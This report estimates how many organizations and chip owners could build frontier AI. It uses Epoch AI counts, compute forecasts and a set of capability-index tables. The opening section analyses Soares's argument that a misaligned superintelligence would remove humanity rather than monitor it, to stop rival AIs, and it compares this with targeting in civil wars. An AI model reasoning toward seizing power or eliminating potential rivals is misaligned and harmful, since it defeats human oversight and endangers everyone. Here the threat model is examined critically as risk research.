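# How many people and organizations could build frontier AI, and how quickly that population grows

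## The argument about rival AI and what a head count would have to show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies build them, using very large numbers of specialized chips and highly trained staff. How many other people and organizations could do the same, and how fast their number grows, matters for export controls on chips and for the debate over publishing AI models for anyone to download. It also matters for an argument about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Suppose such an AI were misaligned, with goals its makers never intended, and came to hold more power than any government. Humans might be unable to hurt it, but since they had built it, they could perhaps build a rival AI, meaning another AI that could compete with or obstruct the one already in power.

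Most people could not build a frontier model, although the argument is usually stated in terms of "humans" as a single group. If the ability is limited to a small group that outsiders can recognize, the threat to the AI comes from that group. If almost any society with universities and a power grid could build one given time, there is no such group, and "humans" is the right word. A count can help settle which of these is true, if it is clear what is being counted.

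### The argument as Soares gives it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the argument in a short post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which answers people who expect an indifferent AI to leave humanity alone. His main reply is that living things contain energy the AI could use, and that the biosphere would freeze anyway if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light. He gives the rival-AI argument second, as another reason for the same outcome, which he calls overdetermined.

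He argues that a humanity that has just produced one superintelligence could "cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". People alone might stand no chance against the first, but a second could in principle be a problem for it. He thinks taking humans apart for materials would probably be easier than building infrastructure that could withstand whatever they produced next. In a footnote, he adds that removing humans also sounds easier than monitoring them well enough to detect and stop every attempt while clever humans do their best to subvert the monitoring. In another, he suggests that the AI might act before it had any better use for the matter in human bodies, to keep humans from creating other AIs in the meantime.

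With the steps written out, the argument has five premises.

1. An AI far more capable than humans holds power and places no value on human survival.
2. Humans, having built one superintelligence, could build another if nobody stopped them. (A head count can test this premise, by asking whether "humans" means all of them or a subset.)
3. Humans without such a machine could not threaten the AI, but a second superintelligence could.
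4. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent humans from building one.
5. Removing humans costs the AI less than monitoring them, and less than making itself safe against any rival they might build.

These premises imply that the AI removes humans. Soares acknowledges in the discussion under the post that the indifference in premise 1 needs a separate argument. Commenters there dispute premise 5, mainly by arguing that a superintelligence would need very few resources to guard against humans.

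Premise 2 treats humanity as the builder of the first superintelligence, although in the story a particular organization trained it, with particular staff and chips. This is easy to miss because the premise only says that what happened once could happen again, which makes it look like the safest of the five. Perhaps a dozen organizations could have trained that first system, or perhaps ten thousand. The number also matters for premise 5, because if it is small, the AI might be able to watch a few thousand people, or control the machines they need, instead of removing billions. Soares compares removal with "pervasive monitoring" and does not consider more limited monitoring.

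Soares's clause "if left unchecked" makes the ability in question hypothetical, since it refers to what people could do if nobody interfered. Laws, export controls and the AI's own countermeasures would therefore be ways of checking an existing ability, and by definition do not reduce it. A head count can bear only on the rival-AI argument. If an AI wanted the energy in the biosphere, the number of people who could train a model would not affect that motive.

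### Why anyone would target a category

When only a subset of a population poses a threat, a powerful actor has to tell its enemies from everybody else, which is an old problem in the study of war. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) distinguishes selective from indiscriminate violence by the level at which the perpetrator decides guilt. Violence is selective when the perpetrator tries to establish what an individual has done, and indiscriminate when the perpetrator relies instead on guilt by association with a group such as a family, village, region or nation. Indiscriminate violence in this sense is seldom random. Even perpetrators who do not know whom they want usually go by some rough criterion, most often location. Kalyvas (2012) restates the idea in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, where he calls the method "collective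 profiling" and gives ethnicity, religion and place of residence as examples of the criteria used.

Violence against a category therefore falls under indiscriminate violence in Kalyvas's scheme. Other researchers separate the two. *Seeking Safety*, an article based on fieldwork in Colombia, distinguishes "collective" targeting, where the victims share a characteristic, from both selective and indiscriminate targeting, because civilians who face it have different ways of staying safe. *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "group-selective", which it credits to the political scientist Scott Straus, for violence in which the perpetrator discriminates between groups but not among the people inside the chosen group. The three-way version fits the AI case better because it separates an AI that would treat everyone able to build a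 rival as a threat, and so act against a category, from one that would remove all of humanity without selecting at all.

Perpetrators fall back on categories because they lack information about individuals. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. Insurgents dress and work like the farmers around them, and the farmers, out of sympathy or fear, mostly do not point them out. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with insurgents. Targeting by category requires only a trait that a stranger can see, whereas selective violence requires someone to gather and check detailed information about each person. But a category includes many people who have done nothing and misses some who have. Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence where information and resources are scarce, and also where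 one side is far stronger than the other.

Less of Kalyvas's theory carries over to a superintelligence than it might seem. He restricts it to violence meant to control a population and sets extermination aside. His best-known claim, that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive, depends on that restriction, because people whom obedience cannot protect go over to the rival side, and the perpetrator loses the cooperation it wanted. The AI in Soares's argument wants no cooperation from anyone. It also might not be short of information. If it knew a great deal about every engineer alive, it would not need a crude category.

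The link between information and the choice of target still holds when applied to rival AI, with one complication. Selective violence in Kalyvas's sense responds to people's actions, and the ability to build a rival AI is not an action. An engineer may have that ability and never intend to use it. An AI that chose targets by ability would therefore be targeting people for a shared trait, even if it had a perfect file on each of them. Good records would only help it identify more accurately who has the trait.

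### Three tests of a group

Whether "people able to build a rival AI" is a workable category depends on the group being bounded, identifiable and closed to entry. A group is bounded if its size stays under some limit for the whole period in question, identifiable if outsiders can tell who belongs to it, and closed to entry if newcomers cannot join quickly.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kalyvas reports that the IRA had around six hundred fighters in the early 1990s, which is about as bounded as an armed movement gets. Britain's domestic intelligence service still spent 44 percent of its budget of many hundreds of millions of pounds on watching the group, because the fighters looked no different from their neighbours.

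Identifiability can also change quickly, without anyone joining or leaving. Steele's *Democracy and Displacement in Colombia's Civil War* describes how democratic elections revealed citizens' political loyalties, after which armed groups on the government's side drove out civilians they took to be loyal to the insurgents. The loyalties presumably existed before the elections, which made them visible to outsiders.

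Closure to entry is the easiest test to overlook, because a count made on one day cannot show whether new members can join. Cederman and colleagues examined state violence against ethnic groups across the world and found that a group whose civilians the state had targeted was more likely to enter a civil war in the following years. The effect was larger for groups that had not rebelled before. They attribute it to anger, fear and the need for protection, which bring the opposition new recruits. AI builders are not an ethnic group, and a recruit to an AI laboratory needs far more training than a recruit to an insurgency. Still, a group's membership can respond to what happens to the group. If everyone now building frontier AI stopped work tomorrow, other people would have a strong reason to learn what they knew. People who do not build frontier AI now but could after a stated period of learning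 form a latent pool. When a group's latent pool is large, its current membership is a poor guide to its membership in ten years.

### What building a model involves

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Building a frontier model involves training, in which a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

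Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software divides text. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text:

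6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, two thousand chips need about 87 days for the job. An organization that owns or controls that many chips is a compute owner for a run of this size. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 24 years, so the organization is not a compute owner for that run unless it can wait that long.

At two bytes per weight, the finished model in this example is a 200-gigabyte file, which can be copied onto a portable drive. Running it takes powerful hardware, but far less than training did. Head counts in AI differ so much mainly because making a model costs far more than having a copy of one.

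Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. People who download one can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to add a skill or change its behaviour, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a strong model, does not require the strong model's weights, so developers can reproduce some of its ability even if its maker keeps the weights secret. The new model often ends up somewhat weaker than the original, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

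All of these are routes of diffusion, the spread of an ability from its first holders to others, and they make it less clear who counts as able to "build" frontier AI. Someone who downloads a sufficiently powerful model hasn't built it, but would pose as much of a threat to an AI in power as someone who had trained one from scratch.

### Three choices before any count

The first choice in a head count is whether to measure actors against a fixed level of performance or against the frontier, which moves. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls as chips improve and methods become public, so the number of actors who can reach it tends to grow. The number at the frontier may stay flat for years, because followers can improve as fast as the leaders and remain just as far behind. Reports that AI is spreading everywhere and reports that a few companies still dominate it may therefore both be accurate.

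For the rival-AI argument, a rival should count only if it is capable enough to challenge the AI that already holds power. This standard is awkward because that AI may keep improving. If it improves faster than any human project could, nobody ever reaches the standard, however many people know how to train a superintelligence, and premise 3 fails for every rival that starts late.

The second choice is how much time to allow. A count of those able to build frontier AI today includes organizations that already have chips, staff and data. Allowing five years adds companies that could hire a team and fill a data center, along with the nearer part of the latent pool. A long enough period also adds people who are now at school.

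Counting individuals is slightly odd, because no single person trains a frontier model. The alternative is to count sufficient teams, where a sufficient team is the smallest group with the skills to reach a stated capability, given chips and money. Suppose 1,000 people have the relevant skills, any of them can replace any other, and the work takes fifty. They could staff twenty separate teams at once, and the ability to do the work would last as long as any fifty of them remained available. In practice, people's skills are less interchangeable, so the scarcest skill limits the number of teams unless others can learn it in the time allowed. For example, if every team needs two people with a speciality that only ten people have, there can be at most five teams, however many general engineers are available.

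These choices fit into one expression. For an actor *a* and a capability *C*, let t(*a*, *C*) be the shortest time, starting today, in which *a* could have a working AI of capability *C* if nobody interfered. Then

N(C, T) = the number of actors *a* for which t(*a*, *C*) ≤ *T*

N(C, T) is the number of actors able to reach capability C within time T. It cannot fall as T gets longer or rise as C gets harder. Any estimate of N must also specify what counts as an actor and whether downloading counts as reaching a capability, because the notation defines neither.

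### One question, three settings

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an easy target. If C is set at its level and T at zero, N counts only the actors who can reach that level today. If they must train the model themselves, N is the number of organizations with enough chips and a competent team. That is more than a handful, since others have had over three years to repeat the feat with better chips and published methods. If downloading counts, N grows to include everyone with suitable hardware and an internet connection, because developers have since released open weights at that level. Neither figure gives much support to Soares's premise, because a model of GPT-4's ability is no threat to a superintelligence, whoever holds it.

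Next, let C be today's frontier and T be two years. N then includes the companies now at the frontier, plus the organizations that trail them by less than two years and can get the chips in time. Two years is long enough to recruit a team or rent computing power, but not to educate a new generation of researchers, let alone create a chip industry where none exists. N therefore stays modest, and someone who follows the news closely could name most of the organizations. If C is instead the frontier as it will stand in two years, N probably shrinks to a handful.

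Finally, let C be superintelligence and T twenty years. Forecasting N from today is close to guesswork, because nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build. The question is easier within Soares's argument, which begins after somebody has succeeded. By then people know it is possible, and some of the knowledge of how to do it has probably spread. In twenty years a ten-year-old can become an experienced engineer, and a country can found laboratories and buy or build the factories it lacks. Today's staff lists and chip inventories would then have very little bearing on who could build it, so it makes more sense to count industrial societies than companies. An industrial society here means any population large and educated enough to run universities, power stations and advanced manufacturing, or to trade for what it cannot make. N might even be smaller than in the GPT-4 case, a few dozen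 societies compared with a great many people with downloads, but those societies would contain most of the human race.

Soares gives no time limit T. An AI that meant to last would have to consider rivals for as long as humans existed, which favours a T of decades or more and a group of potential builders with no clear boundary. An AI that had just taken power and was still weak enough to lose it would care most about the next year or two, when only people who already had the chips and staff could build a rival quickly.

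## Counting the organizations that train frontier models

Most of the organizations that could build a rival AI soonest have already trained a model near the frontier. They are also the easiest to count, because companies announce their models and want people to use them. Counting them means choosing a threshold, finding the models above it, and working out how many independent developers trained those models.

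Most counts use a threshold of training compute, because more compute generally gives a more capable model and a single number is convenient for regulators. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. However, many developers do not publish how much compute they used.

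### Thirty-three models, twelve developers

Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of AI models, had found 33 disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Its staff began with recent releases from seven developers that had enough hardware for a training run of that size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. They then searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for any model that scored as well as the weakest models known to meet that threshold. They also checked the most downloaded large models. Epoch counted variants of one model, such as the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, as a single model.

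When a developer discloses the number of weights and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch can calculate the compute with simple arithmetic. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute, and finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be well under the threshold. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes fall short of the threshold but cannot rule out.

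Twelve developers trained the 33 models. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the American start-up Inflection trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each.

The number of developers depends heavily on the training compute threshold. On Epoch's estimates, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP removes Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA, which leaves eight developers. At 5 × 10²⁵ there are five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. At 10²⁶ there are two, xAI and Anthropic, though Epoch calls the Anthropic estimate speculative. OpenAI and Google might also have reached 10²⁶, since several of their models have no compute estimate.

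A list of models includes only the organizations that have trained one, which are fewer than those that could. None of the 33 models is Microsoft's, but Microsoft had the hardware for a run of this size and surely could have trained one.

A later table from Epoch AI, covering models up to June 2026, adds a thirteenth developer, Alibaba, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen3-Max. It lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3 percent below the 10²⁵ threshold, a gap much smaller than the likely error in the estimate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, DeepSeek's model scores 149.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0, although Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 used nearly seven times as much compute. GPT-5 came out eight months earlier, so better methods may explain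 much of the difference in compute. Still, a count based on 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude DeepSeek and include Aramco, which is hard to defend if the aim is to find the organizations that could build a powerful rival.

### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use the supply of computing power to forecast how many models will pass these thresholds. They start with all the compute available for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth in training compute in Epoch's data, and 3.4, which comes from another forecaster's study of chip supply and gets three times the weight. They then assume that 40 percent of the compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

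Next, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten used about 9 percent. They also assume that the largest run uses between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute. A program then draws models at random until they use up the compute for each size class. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

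The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two results columns are running totals, and the last counts only new models.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
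| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals above a fixed line climb steeply, while the number of models near the largest run barely changes. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let L be the compute of the year's largest run and s its share of all training compute that year, so that the total is L/s. In the middle case of the forecast, models of up to m FLOP use a fraction m/L of that total. Compute is then spread evenly over model sizes, and a narrow band of sizes from m to m + dm contains dm/(s × m) models. Adding up the bands from L/10 to L gives

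number of models within a factor of ten of the largest = ln(10)/s ≈ 2.3/s

In the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, s is about 0.16, which gives between 14 and 15 models, as in the table. L has dropped out. However fast computing power grows, the largest run grows with it, and the number of runs close behind stays the same. For a fixed line C, the sum runs from C to L instead:

number of models above C = ln(L/C)/s

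Here L stays in the formula. If it grows 4.1 times a year, the logarithm rises by 1.4 each year, so each year adds about nine more models than the year before. The medians in the table imply 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48, close to that pattern. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially, as Kumar and Manning also note.

The number of models near the frontier stays steady largely because Kumar and Manning draw s from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028. If computing power spread out and the largest run took only 5 percent of the total, there would be about 46 such models a year. At 50 percent there would be about five. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which gives some support for a flat count. All four fall inside the intervals the method produces for those years, but this is a weak test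 because the intervals are wide and the method's parameters come partly from the same years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar totals with a different method. Epoch projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip performance and training time, then samples models from the historical distribution of sizes below it. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026. Epoch's projection then grows faster, to about 80 by 2028, while Kumar and Manning have 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 a year later. By 2030 Epoch expects 235, assuming that the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by then. With disappointing progress and flat investment the figure is 61, and with a $1 trillion cluster and many more competitors it is 528. Both teams use Epoch's database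 of notable models, so their near agreement about 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data.

Epoch extrapolates slow growth in the number of models near the frontier, from a historical median of three a year to 11 a year in 2030. Its cautious scenario keeps the number at three, and its aggressive one raises it to 56. Epoch describes the historical trend as weak. The number of near-frontier models is the input that matters most for estimating how many organizations could build a rival quickly.

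Both forecasts count models, and Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. Estimating the number of developers from the number of models can go badly wrong. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by the end of 2028, up from 33 in mid-2025. The same twelve developers could produce the additional 132 if each released about three a year. If instead each developer kept to the mid-2025 average of 2.75 models in total, there would have to be sixty developers. The range is narrower for models near the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released two or three of the listed models a year, and at that pace fifteen new models a year would come from five to eight developers.

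### The developers of late 2026

Capability indexes allow a more direct count because they compare what models can do. They suggest that two or three developers are at the very top. An entry of 17 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of six models on the organization's own office tasks. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which appear to be Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A competing index from the testing company Artificial Analysis seems to have a different leader. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes that index, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released on 28 October, in first place and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in second. Google's place at the top is less certain than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it depends on this second-hand copy.

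The next level includes developers whose best model is no more than about six months behind the leader. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months corresponds to about seven points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the June 2026 table with 161.3. Four developers had a model within seven points of that score: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Alibaba missed the cutoff by about one point and Z.ai by less than two, and the margins of error are wide enough that both could qualify. The best listed models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were ten to twelve points behind the leader.

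The gap may have narrowed since. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests models on practical tasks from 44 occupations, with web access and a computer, and ranks them by blind comparison of the results. In late November 2026 the top three were Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 25 points, so they were too close to rank. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google also had models ahead of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. This is one benchmark, and no OpenAI model is in its top fifteen, so it doesn't represent the whole frontier. But it suggests that Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies, were within a few months of the leaders at this kind of work. Adding OpenAI gives seven developers at this level. Z.ai is a borderline eighth. According to Epoch AI's *Leading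 AI companies*, its best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

xAI is the surprising absence. Its Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, yet its Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, was twelve points behind the leader in June, or more than ten months at the usual rate. A very large training run evidently doesn't guarantee a place near the top.

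Only the thirteen developers already mentioned have an estimate above the fixed line of 10²⁵ FLOP. The true number is almost certainly higher now. DeepSeek was at the line in April 2026, and Moonshot was within a factor of two of it in January. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* covered sixteen developers, eight of them missing from Epoch's mid-2025 list: Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, MiniMax, Moonshot, Upstage in South Korea and Xiaomi. The two lists together contain twenty names. Some of the eight have probably never trained a model that large, so twenty is a high estimate for the known developers.

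| Standard | Developers in late 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a broad capability index | Anthropic, OpenAI, probably Google | 2–3 |
| Within about six months of the top | Those three and Meta; on practical tasks also Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot; Z.ai at the edge | 4–8 |
| At least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The twelve of mid-2025, Alibaba, and probably several others | 13 to about 20 |

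Epoch's own descriptions fit the lower rows. Its staff refer to "a handful" of companies at the frontier and to China's six leading AI firms, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers worldwide. Seven or eight is probably a reasonable single estimate of how many organizations could produce something close to the best current model within a few months. The exact figure doesn't mean much, since one new release can move a company into or out of the group.

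### Who has joined and who has left

Companies have entered this group quickly. Former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic in 2021, according to an Associated Press survey of the industry carried by Boston 25 News, and within five years it had caught up with OpenAI. xAI started in 2023 and trained the largest model then known about two years later. Both companies had unusual advantages, since Anthropic's founders had already built frontier models and xAI had an extremely rich owner. Even so, they show that a well-funded team did not need a decade to reach the frontier.

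More companies of this kind are on the way. In late 2026, the start-up publication Newcomer and the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners ranked 100 promising private AI companies, including nine that Newcomer calls model companies. One is Thinking Machines, founded by another group of former OpenAI staff. Newcomer also mentions Safe Superintelligence and Prometheus. Safe Superintelligence has no public product, and its founders include a former chief scientist of OpenAI. Prometheus has raised $18.2 billion to develop AI for physical engineering. None of these three companies is among the developers counted above, so in the notation of the previous section they are missing from N when T is zero. At least one or two of them might well be included when T is two years.

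A merger changes the count only if both sides train frontier models. When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, the number of developers stayed the same because SpaceX had no frontier models. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, turning two laboratories into one.

Other firms have given up training large models. Inflection, which has two entries on Epoch's mid-2025 list, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to selling AI services to businesses. A few months later, Google hired the founders and part of the research team of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. Such exits reduce the count of active developers, but they are weak evidence that the ability to build frontier AI has become rarer, because the people who leave take what they know to a new employer.

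### Errors in the count

The simplest mistake is to count one organization twice. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, listed 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold well below the frontier. They listed Google and DeepMind separately among the leading developers because some of the models predated the merger. They also credited joint models to every partner, which is reasonable for measuring who contributes to research but overstates how many groups could train such models alone. For example, Epoch's later table credits GLM-4.6 to both Z.ai and Tsinghua University, but this doesn't show that Tsinghua could have trained it without Z.ai.

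Many products that seem to come from an AI developer run on another company's model. Rahman and colleagues cite the writing services YouChat and Rytr, which used OpenAI's GPT models, and they could not tell which models some of Salesforce's and Microsoft's chatbots used. Microsoft's Copilot uses the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. Counting every company that sells an AI assistant would therefore give a number far above twenty, and most of those companies would have no assistant to sell if a few suppliers closed.

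Distillation causes a subtler error. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a set of small reasoning models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own, much larger R1. They did well on mathematics tests, but it would have been hard to tell from their scores alone that the training had been cheap and had built on three companies' work. The same month, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much a developer has relied on distillation. This matters more for the rival-AI argument than for most purposes, because if the strongest system were the AI already in power, it could refuse to supply outputs for anyone to train on. Some of the developers in the six-month row of the table may owe part of their position to distillation, so the number that could keep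 advancing without the leaders is somewhere between two and eight, and nobody outside the companies can give a more exact figure.

These three errors all make the group look larger than it is, but secrecy makes it look smaller, because every such list starts from announced models. Rahman and colleagues found many unfamiliar Chinese models by searching news in fifteen languages besides English, but they acknowledge that laboratories may build large models without announcing them, and that they don't know how many have done so. Governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Only two of the 81 models came from government institutions alone, but that count covers only state projects that were public in early 2024, so it doesn't show how many existed. A secret project at the frontier would still need tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them, so chip holdings are a better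 way to detect one than any list of released models.

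## Counting the owners of enough computing power

Counting chip owners includes companies like Microsoft, which have the hardware but are missing from the lists of models. It also gives an upper bound on the number who could build a rival AI soon, since nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of chips.

### From a training run to a number of chips

Researchers usually measure chip holdings in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, brought out in 2022. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips of this generation and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That makes about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. Chips stand idle for part of a run while data moves between them, so Pilz and colleagues assume that training gets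 40 percent of the peak speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so one chip delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by this figure gives about 2,900 chips. The table shows the same calculation for two larger runs. Its cost and power figures are scaled down from those of Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households use.

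| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $100 million | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $1 billion | 43 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | $5 billion | 220 MW |

The costs leave out buildings and power plants, and Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

A slower run needs fewer chips. About 400 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, so extending T in N(C, T) from 100 days to two years also counts owners with only a seventh of the hardware. Few would choose this, because better models would come out long before the run ended, but someone with no alternative might.

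However, 2,900 chips are too few for an organization that still has to work out how to train its model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. An owner of 2,900 chips could repeat a known method if nothing went wrong, but developing a new one would take several times as many chips or several times as long.

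### A ceiling on the number of owners

The world's total stock of chips limits how many organizations can own a given number of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts the total at around 20 million. (Epoch counts a chip with 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100 as 2.3 H100s, though real performance can differ.) Epoch also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that xAI held about 3 percent.

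That left roughly 5.2 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. If each of the other owners had held exactly 145,000, there would have been 36 of them. Adding the six companies gives a ceiling of about 40 owners able to do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The same calculation gives ceilings of 185 owners for 10²⁶ FLOP and 1,800 for 10²⁵. The true numbers must be much lower, because some owners hold far more than the minimum and many hold far less.

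Compute owners are the easiest of the relevant groups to put an upper limit on, because a chip can be in only one data center at a time, and each H100 in a large cluster costs about $35,000 with its supporting hardware and draws 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the cooling. The number of people who know how to train a model has no such limit, since one person can teach another without losing the knowledge. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the ceilings on compute owners for late 2026 are more than twice as high.

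### Owners at each level

Data on individual clusters give a minimum to compare with these upper limits. According to Epoch AI's data on large sites, six companies each owned at least one data center with more than 145,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (Epoch's name for xAI since its merger with SpaceX). The largest site had about 760,000. If all of its chips could work on one job at the usual efficiency, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours. Epoch projects that CoreWeave and Fluidstack, which rent out chips, will join this group by the end of October, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, in December.

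Alibaba's largest listed site has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, just short of 145,000, but its sites together almost certainly hold more than that. The list is also incomplete. Epoch AI says its data on large sites cover only a minority of the world's AI compute.

At a threshold of 29,000 chips, the group also includes Alibaba and Nscale, another company that rents out chips. Tesla has a cluster equivalent to roughly 66,000 H100s, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which would be around 75,000 H100s. The group also includes a government laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in the United States, whose El Capitan supercomputer has 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100s. That makes thirteen named owners. There are certainly others,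 because Epoch treats all Chinese companies as a single owner in its ownership data and mentions dozens of small cloud companies without listing their holdings.

Governments and universities used to make up much more of this group. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer belonged to another American government laboratory, Oak Ridge, and companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. By 2025 they owned about 80 percent. Public money may bring some governments back into the group. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025) describes the European Union's plan for 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for a training run well above 10²⁵ FLOP but below 10²⁶.

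At 2,900 chips the group is much larger and harder to count. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips, though many may have too few. Air Street Press lists 24,000 H100-class chips at the cloud company Voltage Park and nearly as many in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists smaller holdings, including 8,192 H100s at the Indian company Nidar, about 4,000 similar chips at SoftBank and up to 10,000 newer ones at Deutsche Telekom. A national system in Taiwan, with 1,760 chips, is below this threshold, but it could finish the same run in about five and a half months.

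| Run completed in 100 days | Ceiling at the end of 2025 | Owners named here | Rough estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 | 8 | 10–20 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 185 | 13 | 30–60 |
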